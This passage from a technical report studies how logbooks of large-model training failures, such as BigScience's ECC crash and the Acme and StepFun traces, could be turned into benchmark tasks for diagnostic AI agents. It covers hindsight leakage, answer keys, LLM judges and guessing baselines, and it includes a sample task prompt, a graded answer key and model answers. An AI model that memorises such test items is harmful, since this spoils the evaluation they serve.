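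Lablup also counted how often each node was left out of a 60-node job. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of these exclusions. The counts are not a reliable answer key for faulty nodes, because none of the three appears among the 10 failures with an XID code. Operators often kept these nodes out deliberately, by giving them small jobs, because they suspected the nodes were slow.

Other exclusions are harder to interpret. Node gpu085 was absent for 393 hours, almost none of which overlapped with small jobs, and Lablup suggests that the scheduler happened not to pick it. If the scheduler chose at random, a node would miss about 80 hours on average over the 73 days. Node gpu085 also had two NVLink failures on 23 October, so it may well have been under repair for part of the 393 hours.

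Lablup's recovery figures need similar care. It reports success rates of 33.3% for automatic retries and 12.5% for manual restarts, but the first is based on whole chains of attempts (4 of 12 got training going again) and the second on single sessions (13 of 104). Lablup acknowledges that this favours automatic retries. The chains contained 61 retries, so if each successful chain had one successful retry, only about 7% of retries worked. One chain accounts for 30 of the failures, and without it the rate is about 13%, almost the same as for manual restarts.

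Some retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement, which left too few nodes to start the job. An agent looking only at GPU metrics would have had little chance of finding the cause.

Contracts and confidentiality rules prevent Lablup from releasing the measurements or the job history. Test writers can use these cases as models for their own tasks, but they would have to produce the evidence themselves.

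### Released traces

Shanghai AI Laboratory released data from Acme, a data centre where it used 4,704 GPUs to develop language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of work there in 2023. It sorts 2,575 failures into 29 types, grouped in three categories.

| Category | Failures | Share of failures | Share of GPU time used by failed jobs | Most common type |
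|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 281 | 10.9% | 82.1% | Connection error |
| Framework | 404 | 15.7% | 14.7% | Assertion error |
| Script | 1,890 | 73.4% | 3.2% | Type error |

Most failures were programming mistakes or oversights that stopped a job within minutes. A test with the same proportions would mostly cover missing files and wrong data types, and only about a tenth of it would cover the infrastructure failures that used up most of the GPU time.

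To label the failures, the researchers used fixed rules and a language model to extract errors from the logs, then checked and corrected the results by hand. Many labels still describe an error message rather than the fault behind it. In one example from the paper, a job reports an NCCL timeout, a CUDA error and several runtime errors, and the CUDA error is the root cause. Identifying the CUDA error is useful, but it could itself come from broken hardware or a bug in the program.

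The paper explains one type of failure in more detail, in which some long jobs failed after about 27 hours because the operating system killed a process that was loading data. The engineers traced this to a memory leak. The data loader's helper processes initially share memory with the main program, and the system makes a separate copy of any part that one of them changes. Python updates a counter inside an object even when a program only reads it, so reading a long list can gradually copy it into every helper. The engineers avoided the problem by not using helper processes. This would also have avoided most other leaks in those processes, so it doesn't confirm the explanation.

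The public data doesn't include the evidence behind these labels. Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace* lists the size, type, timing and final state of 880,740 jobs, along with measurements of how heavily the machines were used. None of the fields it describes contains an error message or one of the 29 failure types. A sample entry shows a 64-GPU job that failed eight seconds after it started, but gives far too little information to diagnose the failure. The entry lists the job's duration as 18 seconds because it includes 10 seconds in the queue, although the field's definition excludes waiting time.

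*InfiniteHBD-Trace*, from the Chinese AI company StepFun, labels faults on 400 GPU servers over 348 days from March 2024 but includes no logs or measurements. Its sample entry lists a server as out of service for 6.7 hours with a "GPU xid Error" but doesn't give the code. About 25% of the faults are labeled "Unknown Error". Another 17% are labeled as stress-test failures, which records how operators noticed the fault but not what it was.

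### Shorter accounts

Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* is a guide to setting up and running a cluster of 4,088 GPUs. It describes many specific faults, though not in a dated log. In one, the software that managed the network couldn't detect any of its 320 switches. Imbue and its partners confirmed that the switches had power and were connected, then checked the wiring list and found that the design had produced eight separate networks instead of one.

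Imbue also released scripts for checking the health of a node, which an agent could use as realistic tools. Imbue says to expect about 3% of machines to break each week, but that a few machines cause most of the trouble until someone repairs them properly. One node in Lablup's study failed three times in six weeks, which fits this description.

The remaining logbooks on ML Engineering's list, for GLM-130B, IDEFICS-80B and BloombergGPT, would be good places to look for more cases.

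A public log isn't necessarily free to copy into a benchmark. Shanghai AI Lab encourages academic use of its trace and includes a licence file. For other records, a test writer should check the terms of each log, dataset and code repository separately.

### The records side by side

The dates below refer to the training or data collection where known, and otherwise to publication. A dash marks details missing from ML Engineering's list.

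| Record | Date | Scale | Evidence available | Causes confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 2021–22 | 992 GPUs | Chronicle with brief entries | Rarely |
| BigScience 13B and 104B | 2021 | 13 and 104 billion parameters | Chronicles, log excerpts and metrics | One clear case |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 384 GPUs | Chronicle, full logs and metrics | Often only a working fix |
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130 billion parameters | Logbook | — |
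| IDEFICS-80B | 2023 | 80 billion parameters | Chronicle and learning log | — |
| BloombergGPT | 2023 | 50 billion parameters | Section of a paper | — |
| Acme | 2023 | 4,704 GPUs | Job states and machine use, with a licence file | A few, in the paper only |
| DeepSeek's A100 cluster | 2023–24 | 10,000 GPUs | Failure counts, some by date | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,384 GPUs | Failure counts | Categories only |
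| StepFun | 2024–25 | 400 servers | Fault times and labels | Labels only |
| Marin 32B | 2025 | 32 billion parameters | Metrics, plots and discussions | Remedy well supported; data faults largely explained |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 384 GPUs | Detailed account with plots and settings | Yes, for the seed bug and data loader |
| Solar Open cluster | 2025 | 504 GPUs | Statistics and worked cases; raw data not public | Some |
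| Imbue 70B | Updated 2026 | 4,088 GPUs | Guide and health-check scripts | Some, with little raw evidence |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 1.6 trillion parameters | Short description of loss spikes | No |
| AuroraGPT | 2026 | Includes an 80-billion-parameter model | Notes on individual failures | Not for the silent hang |

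## How would a logbook entry be turned into a task?

To turn a past failure into a task, a test writer gives an agent what the engineers could see at a certain moment, asks what went wrong, and compares the answer with what the engineers learned later. A crash in BigScience's 13-billion-parameter run is a good candidate because the chronicle includes the error messages and the engineers asked somebody outside the team to check their diagnosis.

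### Two crashes and one bad node

In August 2021 the model was training on 64 nodes of four GPUs each. The engineers had queued the work as a Slurm job array, a series of jobs that start automatically one after another. One job trained for many hours, then crashed near iteration 43,680 with an uncorrectable ECC error. Nobody was around to notice, and Slurm started the next job, which failed during startup with an "out of memory" error.

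The engineers concluded that one GPU had a hardware fault and that Slurm had given the second job the same node. They contacted Jean Zay's administrators, who confirmed that one of the nodes was faulty. The next job ran without that node, and training continued.

ML Cloud's *Known Issues*, a help page for a university computing cluster, warns of a similar problem. A node can lose its GPUs and still look free to the scheduler, which may then send it many jobs that each fail immediately.

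The administrators confirmed only part of the diagnosis, though. They found a faulty node, but the engineers only inferred that both jobs had used it. The next job succeeded without that node, which supports the inference.

The chronicle also doesn't explain why a GPU with damaged memory would report that its memory was full. According to NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement*, the driver on GPUs of this generation stops using a page, a small block of memory, after an error of this kind, but losing one page would hardly fill a GPU's memory. A process left over from the first job may still have been holding memory on the node. Since the engineers never had an explanation, the answer key shouldn't require one.

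### Setting the cut-off and collecting the evidence

The writer first chooses a cut-off, the moment at which the agent takes over. If the cut-off falls right after the first crash, the agent can answer by repeating the ECC message. A cut-off after the second crash makes a better task, because the agent has to work out how two different error messages are connected.

The entry contains only one clock time, 08:19:28 on 12 August, when the second job printed a line shortly before it failed. Since the chronicle doesn't record when the engineers noticed the crashes or when the administrators replied, the safest cut-off is the last line of the second job's output. The task has to leave out the third job, which succeeded.

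The writer then collects everything that existed at that moment, including the output of both jobs, the metrics, the Slurm script and the training code. The raw logs are in BigScience's *tr1-13B-logs* (2021), and BigScience published the metrics separately. The first logs were uploaded on 24 September, six weeks after the crash, and the repository was updated in November, so the writer should check that the files contain only what the program printed at the time.

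In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 12 past software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. For each failure, they supplied the code as it stood just before the fix, with some of its earlier history and none of its later history. A logbook task could supply code in the same way. BigScience's engineers had put the 13B code on a separate branch, which should make the right version easier to find.

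The chronicle lacks some evidence that existed in 2021: Slurm's lists of the nodes each job used, the system logs from those nodes, and the results of the administrators' checks. The training output can't replace them, because its error lines don't include the node's name.

### Removing hindsight leakage

Hindsight leakage occurs when a task includes evidence that was written after the cause was known and reveals it. Some of this evidence is easy to delete here, such as the engineers' conclusion, the administrators' reply and the later note about finding a node with a corrupt GPU.

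The engineers' choice of excerpts also gives away part of the answer, though less obviously. The entry shows the two error messages close together, with nearly all the surrounding output removed, so any reader can tell that the two failures are related, which is most of the diagnosis.

Medical benchmarks for AI have a similar problem, which Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* They gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked the models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

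| Description of the patient | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt from records of what was known on arrival | 25.4% |
| Summary of the kind benchmarks use, written by a language model from later notes | 39.7% |
| History from the hospital's discharge notes | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered all three scores but barely changed the gaps between them. The summaries still contained clues to the diagnosis, such as the medical term for black stools in patients with bleeding in the gut.

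The gaps are an upper limit on the leakage. Some of the extra detail may have been known at the time, because the arrival records lacked the doctor's first notes on what the patient reported. Training logs are less prone to leakage because the program wrote them before anyone had a diagnosis.

The writer should therefore replace the engineers' excerpts with the complete output from the start of the first job to the cut-off. If any text has to be removed, the writer should leave no marker in its place, because Zhu and colleagues found that placeholders could become clues. Running the same agent on the excerpts and on the complete logs would give only a rough idea of how much the engineers' selection helps, because longer logs are also harder to search.

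Removing too much from an entry can take away evidence the agent needs. In one of the truck cases, a vehicle stopped at the edge of a ramp after briefly exceeding its speed limit, and the person who reported it blamed the speed control. Seegers and colleagues' system hid that theory from most of its agents but kept the speed observation. One of those agents used the observation to find the real fault, which was in the code that detects dangerous ground. In the 13B case, the agent should likewise see that the second job started automatically, but not why the engineers thought it had failed.

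### The question and the answer key

The question can leak the answer too. "Why did both jobs fail?" suggests a common cause, and "Which node is faulty?" gives away almost everything. A more neutral prompt might read:

> It is the morning of 12 August 2021. A 13-billion-parameter language model is training on 64 nodes with four GPUs each. Slurm starts the jobs automatically from an array, and the latest job has just stopped. The folder contains the training output, metrics, Slurm script and code available at this point. You cannot run anything on the cluster. Explain why training is not progressing, and distinguish what the evidence establishes from what you infer. Say what you would check and what should happen before another job starts.

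The prompt doesn't mention that the errors lack node names. An agent should discover that for itself.

The answer key has to separate the parts of the diagnosis by how well the record supports them.

| Part of the answer | Support | Needed for full credit? |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU in the first job had a memory error it couldn't correct | The error message | Yes |
| The second job probably used the same faulty node | The engineers' inference, partly confirmed by the administrators | Yes, as the likeliest explanation |
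| The model had not outgrown the GPUs' memory | The second job failed before creating the model | Yes |
| The output doesn't identify the node | The engineers' own account of the logs | Yes |
| Someone should find and remove the faulty node before restarting | The next job succeeded without it | Yes |
| Why the GPU reported that its memory was full | None | No |

A full-credit answer could be quite short:

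> An uncorrectable GPU memory error stopped the first job. The second job reported an out-of-memory error before it had created the model, although the same settings had been training for many hours. Slurm most likely reused the node with the bad GPU, but this is an inference because the logs do not name that node. The next steps before restarting are to get the node lists for both jobs, ask the administrators to test the nodes that appear in both, exclude any that fail, and check for processes left over from the first job.

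Comparing the lists might not narrow the search much. If Slurm gave the second job the same 64 nodes as the first, the lists would be identical, and somebody would still have to test the GPUs.

The following answer deserves only partial credit:

> An uncorrectable memory error on a GPU stopped the first job. The second job ran out of GPU memory. Reduce the micro-batch size and restart from the last checkpoint.

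It gets the first crash right but only restates the symptom of the second. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test that uses reports of cloud-service failures, describes this as a common weakness. Many root causes have the form "A due to B", and models tend to give A, the consequence, without identifying B.

The recommended fix of reducing the micro-batch size (the number of text samples a copy of the model processes at once) is also impossible, because the engineers had already set it to 1. Restarting without checking the nodes would risk a third crash.

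On Seegers and colleagues' five-point scale, an answer needs a 4 to count as correct, meaning that a fix based on it would be made in the right place. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to medical answers, which must lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis would. The partial answer fails both tests, but it identifies a real part of the problem, so a 3 seems fair.

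The writer should also list plausible wrong answers in advance, so that a grader doesn't accept one because it sounds technical.

| Wrong answer | Why an agent might give it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs more GPU memory | The second job's error message | The settings had worked for many hours, and the program had not created the model yet |
| The gradients exploded | The log gives the gradient norm as 17,224.723 | The loss was a normal 2.64, and dividing the norm by the loss scale gives 0.13 |
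| The code that computes the gradients has a bug | The first job was running that code when it crashed | The same code had worked for more than 43,000 iterations |
| The program failed to compile | The last progress message before the second crash was about compiling | The error came from a barrier, a point where all the processes wait for each other |

In this case, the log contains good evidence against a real memory shortage, although a shortage is a sensible first guess. LUMI's *Known Issues*, a help page for users of a European supercomputer, tells them to question their own code before blaming a node.

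The gradient norm is misleading because it probably still includes the loss scale, which a later version of DeepSpeed divides out before storing the norm. Leaving the number in the task is fair because the engineers had to deal with it too.

### Three ways to present the case

The same crash could become a fixed package of files, a case in which the agent has to request each piece of evidence, or a choice of what to do next.

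| Format | What the agent must do | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evidence package | Interpret the files | Node lists and system logs |
| Evidence on request | Decide what to look at, then interpret it | Answers to many reasonable requests |
| Next action | Choose what to do before the cause is certain | The results of the actions nobody took |

A fixed package is the easiest to build and gives every agent the same evidence. Its weakness, according to *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is that it doesn't test whether an agent can find evidence by deciding what to inspect next. Someone has already decided which files matter, so in the 13B case an agent would receive the output of both jobs without having to think of looking at the earlier one.

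Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from a medical journal into a benchmark. A doctor or model starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when asked for results that the published case didn't contain, but this hinted that the request was off track and discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry. The researchers then had it invent results that fitted the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies, some taken from the case and some invented, and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, though they agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

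Zhu and colleagues' findings are also fairly reassuring about whether invented test results leak the diagnosis. When they simulated laboratory tests, telling the simulator the diagnosis made almost no difference to how strongly the results pointed to it. But invented results can contain too little diagnostic information. Those from models prompted to act as gatekeepers kept only 16 to 62% of the diagnostic information in the real results.

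Inventing results would work badly for the 13B crash. The most useful request would be for the lists of nodes that the two jobs used. A gatekeeper that made up those lists would have to decide whether the jobs shared a node, which is the fact that settles the case.

*Safe to Stop?* (2026), another medical benchmark, instead returns a standard "no recorded result" message and still charges the agent for the request. It describes its cases as logged records, which can't simulate what would have happened if a doctor had ordered different tests. Returning this message is more honest, but it could still give the kind of hint that Nori and colleagues wanted to avoid.

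For the 13B crash, the task writer should distinguish information the engineers couldn't see from information that is now missing from the public record. If the agent asks which node printed an error, it should be told that the output doesn't show this, as was true for the engineers. If it asks for Slurm's node lists, it should be told that they existed but have not survived. Warning the agent at the start that some files are missing would make that reply less of a hint.

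Wang and colleagues avoid many of these gaps by causing the failures themselves. They create a fault in a live cluster, save what the diagnostic tools return, and replay those responses to every agent. In their 754 cases, agents choose what to inspect, and those that run the same check get the same response. Nobody saved the diagnostic tools' responses on Jean Zay in this way, so a test writer would have to reproduce a similar failure on another cluster.

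If the task is to choose the next action, an earlier cut-off is better. Suppose the first job has just crashed and Slurm is about to start the next one. The agent could let the array continue, pause it and test the nodes, reduce memory use, or return to an older checkpoint. The record gives the result of the first option, because Slurm continued the array and the next job failed at once.

The chronicle doesn't show how the other options would have turned out. Even the successful third job is hard to interpret, because the chronicle doesn't record whether the engineers excluded the bad node, the administrators took it out of service, or Slurm happened to assign other nodes. Someone with experience of such clusters would have to rank the options.

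That person shouldn't mark the automatic restart as wrong by default. *Fault Tolerance*, a guide to keeping training runs going, recommends job arrays so that a new job is ready after a crash. It also recommends checking that Slurm removes bad nodes by itself, which apparently didn't happen here. If the fault had been temporary, an immediate restart would have saved hours.

The best available action may also have two parts. *SLURM for users* describes how to exclude a node that is broken but still listed as idle, which is easy for anyone who knows the node's name. The engineers didn't know it, so an agent that answered "exclude the faulty node" would also need to say how to find that node.

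### Two conversions that fail

The 13B run's unexplained loss jump can't be turned into a sound task because its cause is unknown, which leaves the writer without a correct answer for the answer key. If the writer chose bad data or the loss scale as the answer, the task would only test whether agents made the same guess. The jump would otherwise be better material, since the chronicle has the log lines from before and after it, the cut-off is obvious, and there is no later diagnosis to remove.

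The conversion fails much earlier for the row "Faulty GPU: 148" in Meta's Llama 3 table, because the row has no date from which to set a cut-off and no evidence to collect. Lockwood's online notes list the same row alongside definitions of failure rates, which is a more suitable use for it.

### When the evidence doesn't settle the cause

"The evidence is not enough to determine the cause" can be a valid answer key, but the task writer has to show that it's true. The engineers' failure to find a cause doesn't prove it, because they were busy and a more patient reader might find something in the full logs that they missed.

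*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) is a test based on psychiatric cases. The model sees each case in stages and can give a diagnosis, ask for more information or abstain. Psychiatrists mark the earliest stage at which the information is sufficient, or mark the whole case as insufficient. Engineers could mark training failures the same way, provided they read the complete evidence package and not just the chronicle.

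The 13B run's unexplained shared-memory crash would be a reasonable candidate for a task. A good answer would reject a steady shortage as the cause, keep open both a brief shortage and a fault on one node, and ask for the memory use on the failing node at the moment of the crash; "unknown" alone would not be enough.

The ECC crash contains a smaller question of this kind, about which node was faulty. If no line of the output can be tied to a node, nobody can tell from the logs, so an agent that names one has made it up. Asking this within a solvable case means an agent can't get full marks by declining to diagnose anything.

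### How many incidents survive the filters

The chronicle of the 13B run describes about ten incidents, according to a count made from its text for this report. The count includes any unexpected problem with the training, or with the files and model it produced, that somebody had to explain. It leaves out planned changes of settings and problems with the team's software tests. The two crashes on either side of the automatic restart count as one incident, as do the loss jump and the smaller spike that followed it.

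An incident must pass three filters to become a task. First, the chronicle must include program output or measurements from the incident. Second, a later event, an independent check or simple arithmetic must confirm the cause. Third, a writer must be able to remove the hindsight and still leave enough evidence to diagnose the failure. This last filter matters only for incidents that pass the other two.

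| Incident | Raw evidence | Confirmed cause | Leakage removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training failed on 64 nodes | No | Yes, it worked once the batch was larger | – |
| Shared-memory crash | Yes | No | – |
| Loss jump | Yes | No | – |
| Speed varied between jobs | Yes | No | – |
| Layer files ten times too large | No | Yes, the repaired files were ten times smaller | – |
| Long waits between jobs | Yes | No | – |
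| Training could not use 96 nodes | No | Yes, by arithmetic | – |
| ECC crash and failed restart | Yes | Yes, the administrators found a faulty node | Yes |
| Lower efficiency on 128 nodes | No | No | – |
| Wrong activation function in the converted model | No | No | – |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **1** |

Of the ten incidents, five have raw evidence, and only one of those five has a confirmed cause. That incident also passes the leakage filter, provided the writer uses the full logs instead of the engineers' excerpts, so the ten incidents yield one task.

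Some of these decisions were close. The engineers attributed the lower efficiency at 128 nodes to pipeline stages waiting for work. By the usual formula, a four-stage pipeline would be idle about 9% of the time on 64 nodes and 16% on 128, so they were probably right, but the chronicle doesn't give the speeds that would confirm it. The long waits in the job queue became shorter when the engineers started submitting jobs in arrays. That fix worked, but it doesn't establish why the waits had been so long.

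A task writer who looks beyond the chronicle might get as many as four tasks. Reproducing the oversized layer files takes only a few lines of code. The raw logs may contain the failed attempt on 64 nodes, and perhaps one on 96, but either task would be very easy if the error message includes the batch size.

Even the arithmetic in a logbook entry needs checking. The engineers decided against using 96 nodes because a batch of 1,024 samples doesn't divide evenly among 384 GPUs. But each copy of the model used eight GPUs, so the batch had to divide evenly among 48 copies, not 384 GPUs. It doesn't, so the engineers' conclusion was right, but an answer key that copied their reasoning would contain a mistake.

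A test with 50 tasks would need about 500 incidents, or 50 chronicles like this one, if every ten incidents yielded one task. If they yielded four, it would need 12 or 13 chronicles. ML Engineering's list had six entries. The rate from a single chronicle may also not hold for the others. Writers could get more tasks from each incident by changing the cut-off or the format, but an agent that had solved one version of the ECC crash would probably solve the rest.

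## Could a score on such tasks be trusted?

If an agent correctly solves 20 of 40 tasks like the one about the ECC crash, it might be able to diagnose about half of such failures. The score might also come from a poor grader, lucky guesses, wrong answer keys, or the agent having read the logbooks during its training.

### Marking an answer right or wrong

The strictest grader checks whether the agent's answer matches a stored label. OpenRCA, a public collection of failures in online services, is scored this way. According to Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, the faulty component and the reason must match the label exactly, while the time can be up to 60 seconds off. A program can run this check instantly and gives the same answer the same mark every time.

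It also fails correct answers that use different words. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) added a step to their agent that converts its answers into the allowed terms before scoring. Training failures make the choice of terms harder, because one event can have several names. For example, PCIe connects a GPU to the rest of its server. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that 43% of PCIe errors on the larger of two Meta clusters came with XID 79, the code for a lost GPU, so "PCIe error" and "GPU lost" could both be fair answers. The writer could show the agent the list of categories, but that turns an open question into multiple choice and makes guessing easier.

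For hardware faults, the grader can instead require the name of the faulty part, but the task writer then has to decide how precise the name must be. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools eight public collections of service failures, some labelled by service and some by machine. If an answer is more precise than the label, the paper's scorer moves the answer up a level, so an agent that names one copy of a shopping-cart service gets credit for the service. The same rule would let "GPU 5 on node 12" match "node 12" in an answer key.

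This method can't grade diagnoses of the ECC crash, because the chronicle has no record of which node was faulty. A grader that checked only for the words "faulty GPU" would give full marks to an agent that made up a node number.

A more demanding grader also checks the reasoning. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that a label for the final cause alone can't distinguish reasoning from "keyword luck". In its 400 cases, agents also earn marks for covering key evidence. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) caused the faults themselves, so they could label the steps that connect each fault to its symptom. *DataTrace* (2026), which scores the answer and its supporting evidence separately, cites *OpenRCA 2.0* for the finding that many correct identifications had no grounding in the evidence.

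For the ECC crash, a rubric could give marks for reading the earlier job's output as well as for the points in the answer key. But whoever writes the rubric already knows the answer, so the rubric is another way for hindsight to enter the task. Gopal and Krishnan had this problem when they gave a model the correct cause of each failure and had it reconstruct the evidence leading to it. They warn that a model given the answer can build a chain that the evidence alone would not have singled out.

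A rubric can also penalize an agent for finding a quicker route, so it should require facts rather than a fixed order of steps. The grader should check which files the agent opened as well as what it wrote, since a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Wang and colleagues do this by comparing everything an agent inspected with the evidence the diagnosis requires.

### Language models as judges

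Test writers often use a language model to grade free-text answers. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) does so partly because agents use different names for the same component. Its 50 cases, with five attempts at each, require 250 judge calls for each model tested.

Some of the best recent evidence on such judges comes from law. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people and a model judge marked the same set of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They agreed on 88.3%, and the disagreements were very one-sided:

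| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge's grades would have given an accuracy of 62%, compared with 72% from human grading. It marked 15% of the right answers wrong and only 3% of the wrong answers right. Some of the right answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but not specific enough to pass. Such strictness would be a serious problem for the ECC crash, where the best answer does not name the node.

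*BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, gives a different reason for caution. The judge's marks were on average within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' mean, although the reviewers typically differed from each other by 24 points on the same solution. In a formal test against one expert's marks, a model judge was good enough to replace a human reviewer on solutions written by people, but not on those written by models. Models write all the answers in an agent test, so a judge validated on engineers' answers might still fail.

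Running the judge twice doesn't help much, since a judge can make the same mistake both times. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two model judges with nine people who rated 300 responses. The people's ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so noise in them is unlikely to explain any large disagreement with the judges.

According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers, while judges that have only a reference answer miss what it omits. Averaging several judges can't remove an error they all share. The answer key for training failures should therefore list every acceptable description of each failure, including both descriptions of Lablup's storage bottleneck.

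The writer should also compare the judge with engineers on a good number of answers. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) used GPT-5 to label reasoning mistakes in 3,073 records of agents' work, and two of the paper's authors checked 30 of them. The paper reports a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but doesn't make clear whether this measures agreement between the two people or between them and GPT-5. Thirty is also a small sample, since a judge that is wrong 10% of the time would still get all 30 right about 4% of the time.

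A test of 40 tasks is small enough that two engineers could mark one agent's answers by hand in a day or so. Ten agents making five attempts at each task would produce 2,000 answers, which would probably need an automated judge.

### What guessing would score

On a test with Llama 3's mix of failure causes, an agent with no diagnostic skill could score 35% by always answering "faulty GPU". If the test asked only for the broad category, always answering "GPU" would score 64%.

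The writer can reduce this by using the same number of tasks for each cause, or by keeping the original mix and averaging the accuracy of each category. With *K* categories, *n* tasks in each and *c* correct answers, the averaged score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

If every failure category has equal weight, Llama 3's six cases of silent data corruption count as much as its 148 faulty GPUs. An agent that always blames a faulty GPU scores 100% in one category and 0% in the other 17.

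| Test | Scoring | Score for always answering "faulty GPU" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's mix of 18 causes | Share of tasks correct | 35.3% |
| Llama 3's mix of 18 causes | Average over categories | 5.6% |
| Equal numbers for all 18 causes | Either | 5.6% |
| Equal numbers for the five commonest causes | Either | 20.0% |

Averaging category scores works badly when some categories have very few tasks. In a 50-task test with Llama 3's proportions, the 13 rarest categories would share only nine tasks, so at least four of them would have none. If nine of them had one task each, the score would be an average over 14 categories, and a single task about a power supply would be worth 7 points, as much as all 18 tasks about faulty GPUs.

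Taking an equal number of cases from each row of Meta's table avoids that problem but limits the size of the test. Five rows have only two cases each, so such a test could include no more than 36 tasks, even with perfect records of every failure.

Balancing also removes information that a good engineer would use. It makes sense to suspect the GPU first on a cluster where GPUs fail most often, but in a balanced test this habit costs marks. The fairest solution is to report both scores, each next to what the guesser would get. One can also rescale a score *a* against the guesser's score *g*:

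$$\frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

An accuracy of 50% on Llama 3's mix then becomes 23%.

Another remedy is to ask for more than one thing. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* asks for both the location and the type of each fault, in two sets of failures:

| | First set: chance | First set: best model | Second set: chance | Second set: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10% | 36% | 2% | 11% |
| Type | 20% | 42% | 7% | 10% |
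| Both | 2% | 31% | 0.1% | 3.5% |

Getting both right by luck is very unlikely. The table also shows why a score should be compared with chance. The 3.5% is low, but it is more than 30 times what chance would give, whereas the 31% on the easier set is about 15 times. Some models named the type of fault in the second set less often than random guessing would have.

The odds of a random guess being right can also vary a lot within one test. Bi and colleagues calculated them for each of their 90 cases and found that they ranged from 0.25% to 16.7%, depending on how many components could be at fault.

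Random guessing is still easy to beat. Hu and colleagues tested three simple rules on public collections of service failures. One rule picks the measurement that has moved furthest from its usual range. On several of the systems, either a simple rule or a basic method that came with the benchmark beat every published method. A similar rule for training failures would be a script that returns the last error message in the log. It would fail the ECC task by answering "out of memory". But if it solved half the other tasks, an agent that scored 50% would be doing only about as well as the script.

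### When the answer key is wrong

A restart that works is the easiest thing to mistake for a confirmed cause. The recovery from Argonne's silent hang, for example, fits both a bad node and a passing fault. After a successful restart on a different node, the odds between the two explanations are

$$\frac{P(\text{bad node}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{passing fault}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{bad node})}{P(\text{passing fault})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{bad node})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{passing fault})}$$

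The restart would very probably have succeeded in both cases, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The recovery therefore can't serve as an answer key. Restarting on the same nodes would have been more informative, because success would have pointed to a passing fault.

Operators of a large cluster can't run a separate experiment for each failure, so they assign causes by rule. Kokolis and colleagues did this for 11 months of jobs on two Meta research clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them. Every node ran health checks every five minutes for problems such as uncorrectable ECC errors, broken network links and missing file systems. If a job failed, they attributed the failure to a cause that a check had detected in the job's last ten minutes or in the five minutes after it ended. When checks had detected several possible causes, they used their own rules of thumb to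 choose the most likely one, though some failures were still assigned more than one.

This is a sensible way to decide which node needs repair, but a riskier source of answer keys. The researchers say they "can only observe correlations and not causations".

An accurate alarm can still point to the wrong kind of cause. One group of failures was listed under GPUs because the GPU's system processor kept timing out. Going by the rates in the paper, these made up about 10% of hardware failures on the larger cluster. The cause was a bug in a new version of some code, and a driver patch fixed it. An answer key based on the alarm would mark "hardware fault" as right and "driver bug" as wrong.

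The ten-minute window creates other errors. An alarm just after the job ended may be a result of the crash rather than its cause. When a job hangs, PyTorch's usual timeout is 30 minutes, so an alarm from the moment the hang began falls well outside the window. The next check would catch a fault that was still there, but not one that had cleared.

Some alarms end the job themselves, because the scheduler immediately removes a node and reschedules everything running on it when a check finds a severe problem. The alarm is then the correct reason the job stopped, but it doesn't show whether the fault would have stopped the job anyway. The number of failures recorded under each cause also depends on which checks exist. Missing file systems became one of the main recorded causes of failure in spring 2024, soon after the engineers added a check for them. Kokolis and colleagues think new checks mostly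 reveal problems that were already there.

False alarms are probably a smaller problem. The engineers had tuned the checks so that less than 1% of successful jobs had a failed check. But more than 90% of all jobs used less than a full server, so this figure doesn't show how often an unrelated alarm would occur during a job on hundreds of nodes.

Many failures had no matching alarm. The published rates add up to about a third of hardware failures on the larger cluster, and two-thirds on the smaller one, that were recorded only as node failures. In these cases, the node had probably stopped responding before a check could run.

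Other nodes passed their checks but kept causing jobs to fail. The engineers found 40 of these "lemon nodes" by looking at each node's history, including its repair tickets, error codes and failed jobs. More than 85% of them then failed a test. Someone investigating just one of the failed jobs might have seen no sign that its node was bad.

The number of jobs whose owners had chosen to avoid a node did not correlate strongly with the node's failures. Logbook entries may be unreliable for the same reason, since one like the OPT team's "We need to swap out 68" records the same kind of suspicion. Even a fuller record can be interpreted in more than one way, as the estimates of OPT-175B's downtime show.

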